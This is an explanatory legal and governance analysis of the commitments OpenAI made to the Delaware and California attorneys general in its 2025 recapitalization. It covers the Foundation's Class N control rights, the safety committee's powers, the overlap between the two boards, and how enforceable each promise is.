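# Attorney-general conditions on OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization and how firmly they bind

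## How did two attorneys general come to review OpenAI's structure?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still controls it. On October 28, 2025, it completed a recapitalization in which investors, employees and the charity exchanged their old interests in the business for ordinary stock in a new corporation, OpenAI Group PBC ("the company" below). The charity was called OpenAI, Inc. until that month, when it was renamed the OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation" below, even for earlier years).

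The attorneys general of Delaware and California each examined OpenAI's recapitalization plan for a year or more. Each agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments, about twenty in all, on matters such as who appoints the company's directors and who can stop the release of a dangerous AI model. A company that promises to put safety ahead of profit usually writes the promise into its own certificate of incorporation, bylaws or contracts, which insiders can change by following the set procedure. OpenAI also made its promises to two states. Whether that binds it more firmly depends in part on the power that charity law already gave the two attorneys general over OpenAI.

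### Charities, their directors and the state

A nonprofit corporation has no owners, and its certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with a state, commits its assets to a stated purpose. OpenAI's founders filed theirs in Delaware on December 8, 2015, and a copy is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California. Under the certificate, the corporation cannot issue stock, its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and none of its income or assets may benefit a private person. If it dissolves, whatever remains after its debts must go to another charity or to a government.

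Such a corporation is charitable because of its purpose. OpenAI's purpose in 2015 was to fund research on artificial intelligence and spread the resulting technology for the public's benefit. By April 2020 OpenAI had amended it to ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

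People who manage property or a business for others owe them a fiduciary duty, a legally enforceable obligation to act in the others' interest rather than their own. Directors of an ordinary corporation owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charity's purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court described a charity's directors as having "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general from legal scholars, economists, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, bases much of its argument on that judgment.

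Stockholders can sue directors who breach their duty or vote them out, but charities have no stockholders. Under OpenAI's early bylaws, only the directors could vote on who the directors were. The beneficiaries could not enforce the duty either, because a group as large as humanity cannot hire a lawyer. Delaware law gives that role to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who represents the beneficiaries of nonprofit corporations. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

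Unlike a charity, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation with stockholders, though its certificate of incorporation names a public benefit. Section 362(a) of Delaware's corporation law requires its directors to balance that benefit, the interests of the people whom the corporation's conduct materially affects, and the stockholders' financial interests, whereas a charity's directors serve only its mission. Enforcement differs too. As Not for Private Gain pointed out, only stockholders can sue over how a PBC's directors strike the balance, and the stockholders' own financial interests are part of that balance. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist who covered the restructuring, reported in 2025 that legal scholars could not find a case in which a court had held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its mission.

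The attorneys general cared a great deal whether OpenAI's AI development would stay under a charity, because if a public benefit corporation (PBC) ran it alone, no public official could sue on humanity's behalf over how the directors treated the mission.

### Why both states had a say

Delaware's ground was simple: OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law defines its directors' duties and Delaware's attorney general speaks for its beneficiaries.

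California had authority over OpenAI because it operated in the state. The Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act requires charitable corporations that do business or hold charitable assets in California to register with the state's attorney general and file yearly financial reports. The act exempts hospitals, schools and religious organizations, but it covered OpenAI, an AI laboratory in Mountain View. The state received OpenAI's registration in August 2017. The form calls for charities to register within thirty days of first receiving assets, which OpenAI reported doing on January 7, 2016.

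The extent of California's authority to judge the internal governance of a Delaware corporation was less certain. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation normally governs dealings between a corporation and its directors. Critics of the restructuring told California that the doctrine did not apply here. OpenAI's lawyers mentioned the dispute in a footnote but declined to argue it, saying that OpenAI was cooperating with both offices. The question was still unresolved when the parties signed.

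### The capped-profit company

In its early years OpenAI had no products or revenue. According to OpenAI (2024), a blog post on its own history, the organization believed then that progress would come from the ideas of top researchers and that supercomputers mattered less. Donors gave $137 million in cash by OpenAI's count, or $130.5 million by its critics' count, and cloud providers added computing credits.

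The belief about supercomputers was wrong. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier. By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI, far more than donors would give.

OpenAI responded that year by creating a for-profit subsidiary with a limit on profit. The Foundation moved certain assets into it and in return received an ownership stake equal to their market value, according to an independent valuation that the board had ordered. Investors and employees could also hold stakes, but each stake paid out only up to a cap, and anything above the caps belonged to the Foundation. For example, if an investor put in $10 million under a cap of ten times the investment, the first $100 million of returns would go to the investor and the rest to the Foundation. The first funding round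 raised over $100 million, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion.

Several other safeguards came with the caps. The Foundation's board controlled the subsidiary directly. Investors and employees signed agreements that the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, came before their financial interests. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Only a minority of the directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI reserved governance of AGI for the Foundation, and Microsoft's license did not cover AGI. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, listed most of these safeguards to a Senate subcommittee as what kept OpenAI on its mission.

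The charity's direct control of the business mattered most to the attorneys general because it extended their power over the charity to the business's decisions.

### The plan to end nonprofit control, and the retreat

In November 2023 the Foundation's board fired Altman, then reinstated him within days after nearly all of the staff sided with him. According to Obsolete, investors reportedly objected to the nonprofit's control after that. In the funding rounds that followed, they asked for terms that would release them from funding commitments, or let them redeem their money with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure.

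Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024, in response to news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit PBC. She retained independent counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and coordinated with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. Bonta's inquiry may have begun earlier. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says the inquiry had lasted a year and a half as of October 2025, which, taken literally, means it began in spring 2024.

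OpenAI published its plan on December 27, 2024, for a public benefit corporation (PBC) to "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The Foundation would own shares in the PBC, hire a staff and pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors at this scale wanted conventional stock, and that the old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

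Opponents of the restructuring appealed to the attorneys general in April 2025. On April 9 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop it, value the Foundation's assets properly and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI. Not for Private Gain, whose signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. It argued that the price of the Foundation's control did not matter, because no sum could buy back the influence the Foundation already had over how AGI is built. It compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

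OpenAI replied that a laboratory without enough capital falls behind, leaving AGI to companies with no charitable mission. The two sides disagreed about whether control or money does more for the Foundation's purpose. The critics had the stronger argument on one point. OpenAI's stated reason for the change was that investors found the capped interests unfamiliar, which is a reason to replace the caps with stock but does not explain why the Foundation had to give up control.

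On May 5, 2025, OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Bret Taylor, the chair of its board, attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). The Delaware Department of Justice likewise credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both sides had an interest in this account, because OpenAI still needed the two offices' goodwill and the change was a success for Jennings. Still, the accounts agree, and the reversal came while both reviews were open.

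The new plan would remove the profit caps of the 2019 arrangement and give everyone ordinary stock. It would also change what "control" meant. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent Bonta on May 15, describes the Foundation's powers as the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, a right to remove them, and a right of consent to a change of mission or a sale. The directors would have to balance three interests, whereas the old subsidiary's managers had put the mission first. Tyler Whitmer, one of the open letter's signatories, called this "a far cry from the direct control" that the Foundation had over the subsidiary. But the finance chief of SoftBank, the Japanese investor, said on an earnings call that from the firm's point of view "nothing has really changed".

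That warning is fair, and the attorneys general did not treat May 5 as a complete victory for the critics. Jennings spent the following months on the new plan. She wanted the mission to prevail over the PBC's financial interests on public safety, the Foundation to keep control, and the Foundation to get fair treatment in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. Bonta signed a Memorandum of Understanding with the Foundation on October 27, 2025 (the California memorandum). Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on October 28 (the Delaware statement), and OpenAI closed the recapitalization the same day.

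### What an objection would have meant

Delaware's title for its document is accurate, because Jennings chose not to oppose the deal rather than licensing it. Some transactions legally require a state's consent, and California has a statute requiring it for nonprofits that run health facilities. The petitioners had used the hospital conversions of the 1990s as a model, but OpenAI's lawyers answered that those cases relied on a statute that does not cover OpenAI. If the lawyers were right, an attorney general who wanted to stop the recapitalization would have had to sue.

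In Delaware, the claim would have been that the Foundation's directors were breaching their special duty. Not for Private Gain argues from the state's precedents that a transaction that clearly threatens a charity's purpose is beyond the corporation's powers and not binding on it, even if disinterested directors approved it. In California, the petition outlined possible remedies: an order to halt the deal, a proper valuation of the Foundation's assets, and a transfer of those assets to other charities. OpenAI disputed the basis for all of them. Its lawyers wrote that the Foundation's assets were mainly its stakes in the subsidiary, which it had never diverted to private use, and that the petitioners' precedents involved fraudulent fundraising or charities that gave their property to their own members.

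Either state would have had a much stronger case against the December plan than against the May plan, which let the Foundation keep the power to choose the directors. By the autumn, a lawsuit would have been mostly about price and the quality of the Foundation's control, and its outcome was hard to predict.

However, a year in court would have put OpenAI's funding at risk even if it won. The company had told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". SoftBank had committed $30 billion with a right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025), SoftBank reportedly approved $22.5 billion of the $30 billion only in October 2025, on condition that the restructuring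 went through.

The deal also lifted long-standing limits on raising capital, Fortune (2025) reported, and ordinary stock opened the way to a public offering. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, reported that OpenAI had taken the first formal step toward an offering by June 8, 2026, a little over seven months after closing. The attorneys general won their commitments when delay was most expensive for OpenAI. Much of that pressure ended once the deal closed and OpenAI could receive the money.

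### The Foundation's stake and its warrant

According to OpenAI's web page *Our structure*, at closing the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The value of the Foundation's stake implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The Foundation is a minority stockholder, so its control rests on special voting rights that only it holds.

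The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. OpenAI says the condition is that its share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. The higher the price is above that threshold when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would value the company at over $5 trillion. OpenAI calls the possible addition "significant" but has not published the number of shares, so outsiders cannot put a value on it.

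The value of what the Foundation gave up is also hard to estimate, because it lost its claim to all profits above caps that OpenAI never disclosed in detail. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), published after the deal by the organizers of the Not for Private Gain open letter, compares the final stake with the $30 billion that the press had reported in January 2025, which was between 9% and 19% of OpenAI at the valuations of the time. The share grew while the attorneys general were negotiating, but OpenAI's valuation was also rising steeply. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought the Foundation should have received more than half of the company, because its old claim on above-cap profits would be worth trillions if AGI went well. Nobody outside the negotiations can check whether 26% was fair without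 knowing the caps and the warrant's terms.

Not for Private Gain also worried about the warrant. The group understood the condition to be a tenfold rise at any time within fifteen years, and feared that it would tempt the Foundation to favor speed when it should slow a release. According to OpenAI's description, only the price at expiry counts, so a quick early rise would earn the Foundation nothing extra, and the temptation is weaker than the group supposed. Some temptation remains, because the body that must judge whether a model is safe to release also holds an asset that pays only if the company becomes enormously valuable.

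The Foundation's shares alone have already made it very rich. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cites a New York Times report of December 1, 2026 that ranks the Foundation first among American charities.

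## What did OpenAI promise, and in what documents?

Each state has its own document, and the promises in the two overlap heavily. Together they make up what Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* calls a "twenty-paragraph list of demands". The documents differ in legal form. Bonta's is an agreement that both sides signed, while Jennings's is a declaration by her office that she would not object, issued on condition that OpenAI make a set of commitments.

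### The California memorandum

The six-page memorandum (California Attorney General, 2025) is between Bonta, acting for the people of California, and the Foundation. Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed for the state. Renny Hwang signed for the Foundation, although he was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, an OpenAI subsidiary. The parties confirmed in paragraph 26 that both signers had authority, so Hwang's signature is presumably valid, but a lawyer for the business signed the charity's promises to the official who supervises it. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update from the group behind the 2025 open letter, asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel.

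The company is not a party to the memorandum, even though many of the paragraphs are about what "the PBC" will do. Legally, the Foundation promised that a corporation it controls would behave in certain ways. If the company failed to publish a required report, the Foundation would be in breach and would have to use its power over the company's directors to fix the problem. The state's one counterargument is that the memorandum defines "OpenAI" as the Foundation together with its subsidiaries, and in a few paragraphs "OpenAI" makes the promise. But the definition of "Parties" covers only Bonta and the Foundation, and a signature from the company would have settled the question.

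Paragraphs 1 to 21 appear under the heading "Representations", followed by the words "It is therefore agreed". In contract law, a representation is usually a statement of fact that the other side relies on in deciding whether to sign, while a promise about future conduct is a covenant. The 21 paragraphs contain both. One states that the company's certificate has a certain clause, which anyone could check once OpenAI filed the certificate on October 28, a day after the date of the memorandum. Another promises that the company will report to the public every year, which OpenAI could fail to do at any time. A state could complain that a false representation undermined Bonta's reason for letting the deal through, or that a broken promise breached the agreement itself.

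In paragraph 22, Bonta agreed that he "shall not object to the Recapitalization", provided that OpenAI had omitted no material facts, that nothing had changed enough to make its information out of date, and that the Foundation's board approved the deal. He also relied on OpenAI's representation that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the Foundation. In paragraph 28 he added that he was relying "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI had told him, which OpenAI had asserted was accurate in all material respects, and that he waived no rights. So if OpenAI had misstated something important, such as the value of the Foundation's warrant, Bonta could argue that his promise not to object never took effect.

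That protection covers everything OpenAI gave the office during the review, but the memorandum does not list those documents. Under paragraph 25, the written terms are the whole agreement, so Bonta cannot enforce an assurance that OpenAI gave in a meeting but the parties left out of the text. He could probably still complain if the assurance was untrue when OpenAI gave it.

Paragraph 24 sends disputes under the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both parties consented to that court's jurisdiction. This was a gain for California, whose authority over a Delaware corporation was in doubt, because the state can now bring a claim without first having to establish which court may hear it. The memorandum has no clause choosing one state's law for the whole agreement. The Foundation's directors owe their duties under Delaware law, as paragraph 5 confirms, so a San Francisco judge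 might have to apply Delaware law to a California agreement. The parties also set no penalty for a breach.

The memorandum took effect on signing and has no end date. Under paragraph 27, it ends only if both parties consent in writing. The Foundation therefore cannot withdraw on its own, and the agreement does not lapse when Bonta leaves office. It was evidently written to outlast him, since one paragraph refers to the attorney general's discretion as "his/her sole discretion". But a future attorney general and the Foundation could agree to end it, and the memorandum does not require a hearing, court approval or public notice first.

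Signing it also did not protect OpenAI from other claims. Paragraph 23 limits the terms to this transaction and reserves both sides' rights in any other litigation. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta sued the Foundation and the company in the same San Francisco court in November 2026, under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance law.

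### The Delaware statement

Jennings titled Delaware's document a Statement of No Objection, but on the same day *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (Delaware Office of the Governor, 2025) called the outcome a settlement and an agreement. Unlike a statement of no objection, which one office issues alone, a settlement needs the consent of both sides.

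The Delaware Department of Justice says Jennings secured the commitments "as a condition to issuing" the statement. Its account mentions no signature by OpenAI, no court for disputes and no end date. Not for Private Gain cites paragraphs of the statement numbered from 1 to 19. All of them concern what OpenAI will do, and none matches the closing clauses of the California memorandum. The statement may still contain such clauses, since summaries and footnotes often omit them, but there is no published evidence that Delaware has an equivalent of California's paragraphs 24 and 27.

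If OpenAI did not sign, Jennings would need another way to prove that it accepted the terms. She would have a decent case, because OpenAI negotiated with her office for months and closed the recapitalization on the day she issued the statement. Courts also sometimes enforce a promise without a contract when the other side reasonably relied on it, and she could argue that she didn't sue because of these promises. The summary of *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, applies the word "binding" to the California memorandum but not to the Delaware statement, though it lists lawsuits over violations of either document among the new legal tools.

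Jennings needs a contract less than Bonta does, because her authority over the Foundation's directors is not in dispute. If the Foundation ignored a commitment, she could cite the statement as evidence that its directors knew their duty required them to keep it, whether or not the statement itself is enforceable.

### The commitments side by side

Not for Private Gain's footnotes pair most Delaware paragraphs with their California equivalents. The group does not cite Delaware's paragraphs 5 and 10, so the table places them by their position in the sequence and marks them with an asterisk. "Promise only" means that neither the memorandum nor the group's notes mentions another document containing the commitment, although the company's bylaws or policies may repeat some of these commitments.

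Only the Foundation holds Class N shares, which carry the right to choose the company's directors. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the committee of the Foundation's board that reviews the safety of OpenAI's models. The mission-only rule bars the company's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests on safety and security matters.

| Subject | Commitment | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph | Where else it appears |
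|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | 2 | 1 | Company's certificate (Class N shares) |
| Control | Company has the same mission as the Foundation | 3 | 2 | Company's certificate |
| Control | Company publishes the OpenAI Charter as its principles | 4 | 3 | Promise only |
| Control | Foundation's directors act for the mission, with loyalty and care | 5 | 4 | Delaware charity law |
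| Control | Company needs the Foundation's approval for six kinds of change | 7 | 5* | Company's certificate |
| Safety | Mission-only rule | 8 | 6 | Company's certificate |
| Safety | SSC stays with the Foundation and has an "effective approval right" over safety matters | 9 | 7 | Board's written consent of 2024; SSC contract |
| Safety | SSC's chair stays off the company's board but may observe its meetings | 10 | 8 | Promise only |
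| Safety | SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release | 11 | 9 | Unclear; perhaps the written consent |
| Safety | OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others | 12 | 10* | Promise only |
| Resources | Company gives the Foundation staff, technology and services without charge | 13 | 11 | Support and Services Agreement |
| Boards | A second director serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | 14 | 12 | Promise only |
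| Boards | Independent directors form a majority of the company's board | 15 | 13 | Promise only |
| Boards | Company has governance guidelines, conflict policies and three independent committees | 16 | 14 | Company's own guidelines and policies |
| Boards | Directors on both boards take annual training in their duties | 21 | 19 | Promise only |
| Oversight | Company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | 17 | 15 | Promise only |
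| Oversight | Foundation directors meet the state twice a year, and senior company staff quarterly | 18 | 16 | Promise only |
| Oversight | Foundation gives 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes | 19 | 17 | Promise only |
| Oversight | Foundation pays for experts who help the state review those changes | 20 | 18 | Promise only |
| California | Foundation and company keep their headquarters in the state | 1 | – | Promise only |
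| California | Foundation carries out its charitable purpose and holds charitable assets in the state | 6 | – | Foundation's certificate |

Four of the 21 California paragraphs repeat terms in the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI had to file the certificate with Delaware, so anyone can read it, and Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that it is difficult to change. For these four, the agreements add a state official who can enforce rules the company already had. Stockholders can also rely on the certificate, whereas the memorandum applies only to its two parties.

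Eleven paragraphs, more than half, have no other known source. One of them requires an annual public report. Not for Private Gain points out that Delaware does not require a public benefit corporation to tell the public how it is fulfilling its mission. Without the agreements, the company would have no such duty, and if a state agreed to drop the requirement, the company could stop reporting without changing its certificate.

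The commitment on the OpenAI Charter is less clear. In the Charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to a Financial Times report that Not for Private Gain quotes. The 80,000 Hours summary describes the pledge as still binding. But Not for Private Gain, whose statement Whitmer co-wrote, says the pledge would have to be in the certificate to bind the company legally, and that it is not there.

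Under paragraph 4, the company "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The only clear duty is to publish. A state could argue that the company must also follow those principles, but it would be suing over a general description of the company's approach. The paragraph also identifies the Charter by its web address and attaches no copy, which could cause problems if OpenAI edited the page.

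### What California alone obtained

The paragraphs on headquarters and charitable assets have no counterpart in the Delaware Department of Justice's summary or in Not for Private Gain's pairing. The headquarters paragraph has obvious political appeal. Six of the memorandum's nine introductory clauses are about OpenAI's gratitude to California or its value to the state, including thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic impact. Introductory clauses normally explain an agreement without creating duties. The statement that the company will keep hiring in California appears in one of those clauses but not among the numbered promises.

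The headquarters promise is weaker than it looks because it is "subject to" the Foundation board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors concluded in good faith that the mission required a move, they could probably go ahead after giving Bonta's office the 21 days' notice the memorandum requires.

The paragraph on charitable assets is less conspicuous and probably more useful to the state. There the Foundation agreed that it "operates and holds charitable assets in California, which benefit the People of California". Those facts bring a charity from another state under California's supervision law, so the Foundation would find it hard to argue in court later that California had no authority to supervise it.

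### Who decides whether OpenAI has kept a promise

Some commitments are easy to check, such as those about which directors sit on both boards and about giving 21 days' advance notice. Others contain qualifying words that leave it to OpenAI's own directors, at least at first, to judge whether they have been met.

The clearest case is the promise that a majority of the company's directors will be independent. Paragraph 15 excludes employees and managers, and otherwise treats a director as independent if, "in the determination of the PBC Board", the director has no relationship or interest that could compromise his or her judgment. A state that thought a director had a conflict would have to challenge the board's determination, perhaps as one made in bad faith, rather than ask a judge to decide the question afresh. Not for Private Gain raised the concern in 2025 that OpenAI already counted some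 directors as independent despite outside business ties with the company that could bias them.

The Support and Services Agreement is a contract under which the company must supply the Foundation with what it needs, but paragraph 13 qualifies that duty. The company must provide what the Foundation "reasonably requires", and any arrangement for sharing research and intellectual property must preserve its value. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary omits these qualifications and lists what the Foundation will have access to. The qualifications matter less than they might because, if the two sides disagree, the Foundation board's view of what it reasonably needs "shall control". On paper this is one of the strongest terms in the memorandum. In October 2025, however, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, also sat on the company's board, so nearly the same people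 would have been on both sides of any dispute.

Other phrases limit how long a commitment lasts. The Foundation's control over the company's directors and its right to approve major changes last only "so long as" it keeps its Class N shares. Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's own board decides whether to give up those shares. Paragraph 3 confirms that the Foundation's mission will stay the same "as of the Recapitalization", which covers the closing date but not later years. Charity law would still restrict a later change to the mission, but the memorandum adds little to that restriction.

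The promise on teenagers is the vaguest. According to Obsolete, the attorneys general warned OpenAI before the deal that its charitable mission required it to ensure safe deployment, and that their offices would enforce this. Paragraph 12 says only that OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". It specifies no measure, standard or deadline, so almost any safety work would satisfy it. Anyone suing OpenAI over harm to a child would do better to rely on ordinary consumer-protection law.

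### The papers that the public cannot read

The commitments about the SSC matter most for safety, and they depend on documents that OpenAI has not published. Paragraph 9 gives the SSC the authorities that the Foundation's board granted it on September 15, 2024, by unanimous written consent, which lets a board act without meeting if all the directors sign. The memorandum quotes one of these authorities, "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and its affiliates, and indicates that there are others. Not for Private Gain asked OpenAI to release the written consent in November 2025 and was still asking in September 2026.

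The written consent binds the Foundation's own committee but cannot by itself oblige the company to obey that committee. Paragraph 9 therefore calls for a contract between the company and the Foundation that gives the SSC "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". This ties the right to OpenAI's practice before October 2025, which outsiders do not know in detail. If the SSC had reviewed only major public releases, OpenAI could argue that the approval right goes no further. The Foundation must promptly send the contract and any material amendments to Bonta's office, so the state should be able to check the wording, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the contract. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not publicly explained by September 2026 what it thinks "safety and security" covers, and could easily do so by releasing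 the relevant language.

The Support and Services Agreement is also a private contract. Under the main terms given in the memorandum, the company charges nothing, and no one can end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. Unlike paragraph 9, paragraph 13 does not require the text or its amendments to be sent to the attorney general. Bonta's office may have seen a draft during its review, and it can ask about the arrangement at its regular meetings with OpenAI. The public cannot tell whether the agreement gives the SSC its own budget or staff. Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence by September 2026 that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It asked OpenAI to publish figures for the money, people and technology the committee receives.

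## How secure is the nonprofit's power to choose the company's directors?

More is known about the Foundation's right to choose the company's directors than about the SSC's powers, because the company had to write that right into a public certificate. Outside investors would find the right hard to defeat. Its weak point is that nearly all the people who hold it within the Foundation also sit on the company board it is meant to control.

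### What the Class N shares do

In most companies the stockholders elect the directors, usually with one vote for each share, so a holder of 26%, such as the Foundation, can lose every election. But a corporation may give one class of stock special rights, as the company did with the Foundation's Class N shares. The Foundation's directors fill seats on the company's board by voting among themselves, and Microsoft, the employees and the other investors have no say.

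Under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum (2025), the Foundation's board has "the sole power and authority" to appoint company directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice draws the same distinction. The two agreements therefore leave room for someone else to remove directors, and the certificate gives other stockholders a way to do it. OpenAI correctly states on its website that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time", but does not mention the stockholders' right.

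The Foundation can choose the company's directors only "so long as" it holds these shares, and it still held them as of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

Neither attorney general takes part in choosing the company's directors, and the advance notice the Foundation owes California does not cover appointments. The states' influence comes from the duty the Foundation's directors owe to the mission when they use their Class N rights. Not for Private Gain argued in 2025 that an attorney general could step in if those directors appointed company directors who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them. Such a case would be hard to win, because courts usually give directors wide latitude in judging who is fit for a job.

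### When other stockholders want a director out

Not for Private Gain cites Article V of the certificate for the right of the company's stockholders to remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removing a director, the other holders have 74% of the votes. Removal takes 66.7%, so about 90% of their shares must vote in favor. The Foundation can block the removal with allies who hold a little over 7% of the company. Without Microsoft, which held 27% at closing, the remaining holders would have only 47% of the votes, so they could not remove a director over the Foundation's objection.

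The company can issue new shares to raise money, which would reduce the Foundation's percentage stake. OpenAI's published figures are for the closing date in October 2025, so the lower stakes in this table are hypothetical. They are calculated as if the new shares go to other investors and Microsoft's stake shrinks by the same proportion as the Foundation's.

| Foundation's stake | Share of all other votes needed to remove a director | Votes available, out of 100, if Microsoft also opposes removal |
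|---|---|---|
| 26% | 90% | 47 |
| 20% | 83% | 59 |
| 15% | 78% | 69 |
| 10% | 74% | 80 |

The Foundation's stake would fall to 20% if the company issued 30% more shares, and to 15% if it issued about 73% more. Once the Foundation held only roughly 16%, it and Microsoft together would have less than a third of the votes, and the other investors could remove a director without either of them. The Foundation's warrant could raise its stake again, but not until fifteen years after the recapitalization.

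The weakest assumption here is that all shares vote equally. *Not for Private Gain* refers only to "shareholders", and OpenAI says that all equity holders own "the same type of traditional stock". But the certificate authorizes about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a blog post from a firm that files incorporation papers. The percentages change if some of those series have extra votes or cannot vote on removal.

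Paragraph 7 of the memorandum requires the company to get the Foundation's approval before issuing new shares that vote on the election of directors, except for Class B Common Stock issued in an acquisition. That exception would be pointless if Class B shares had no vote on directors. Since only the Foundation can appoint directors, Class B holders probably vote on removing them. If so, the company could dilute the Foundation's vote on removal without its approval by using Class B shares to buy another business.

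Removing directors would gain the investors little. They can remove at most one-third of the company's board in any twelve-month period, which was two of the seven directors at closing and is three of the nine now. The Foundation would choose the replacements, and investors who disliked them would have to wait for the next twelve-month period and gather two-thirds of the votes again. A removed director would still be on the Foundation's board, where investors have no vote, and could help choose the successor.

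The investors' right could still influence directors who want to keep their seats. Not for Private Gain worried that investors could single out the directors they considered too devoted to the mission. The group accepted that the cap and the Foundation's own shares rule out gross abuse, and noted that the Foundation can remove a director with a simple board vote, while investors must organize a much more complicated stockholder vote. On these numbers the investors' right is a minor weakness, provided the Foundation's directors want to resist the investors.

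### Nearly the same people on both boards

At closing the OpenAI Foundation had eight directors, and all but Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 the Foundation added David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial services company BNY, to both boards. In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board. The Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

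When the Foundation's board considers whether to replace a company director, nine of its eleven members are judging a fellow company director or themselves. If the board decides by simple majority, replacing a director takes six votes, so the other two members, Kolter and Christiano, would have to persuade four of the nine. If the Foundation's directors still choose their own successors, as they did under the early bylaws, the same group chooses the members of both boards.

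The overlap between the two boards matters because the company's directors, unlike the Foundation's, must weigh other interests against the mission. The mission-only rule largely removes this difference on safety and security, but the difference remains on other matters, such as lobbying. Not for Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly apply to lobbying.

OpenAI defends the overlap by saying it lets "the mission, long-term incentives, and commercial success advance together" and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. A Foundation board of outsiders would know the company mainly through what its managers chose to report, and might act too late or on bad information. Two boards with different members could also disagree for months about a decision the company needed quickly.

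But OpenAI already has another way to keep Foundation directors informed. Kolter attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, and Christiano will too. An observer hears the discussion without taking on a company director's duties to stockholders. If that works for two directors, it could work for four or five, so the need for information does not explain why nine have to serve on both boards. The argument about speed and unity is better, but it is also an argument against giving the Foundation the separate judgment that the attorneys general were trying to preserve.

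Not for Private Gain argued that if most of the Foundation's directors came to be loyal primarily to the company, the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. It would mainly strengthen those directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit while Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was making an unsolicited takeover bid. The newspaper observed that companies commonly issue such rights to entrench their founders.

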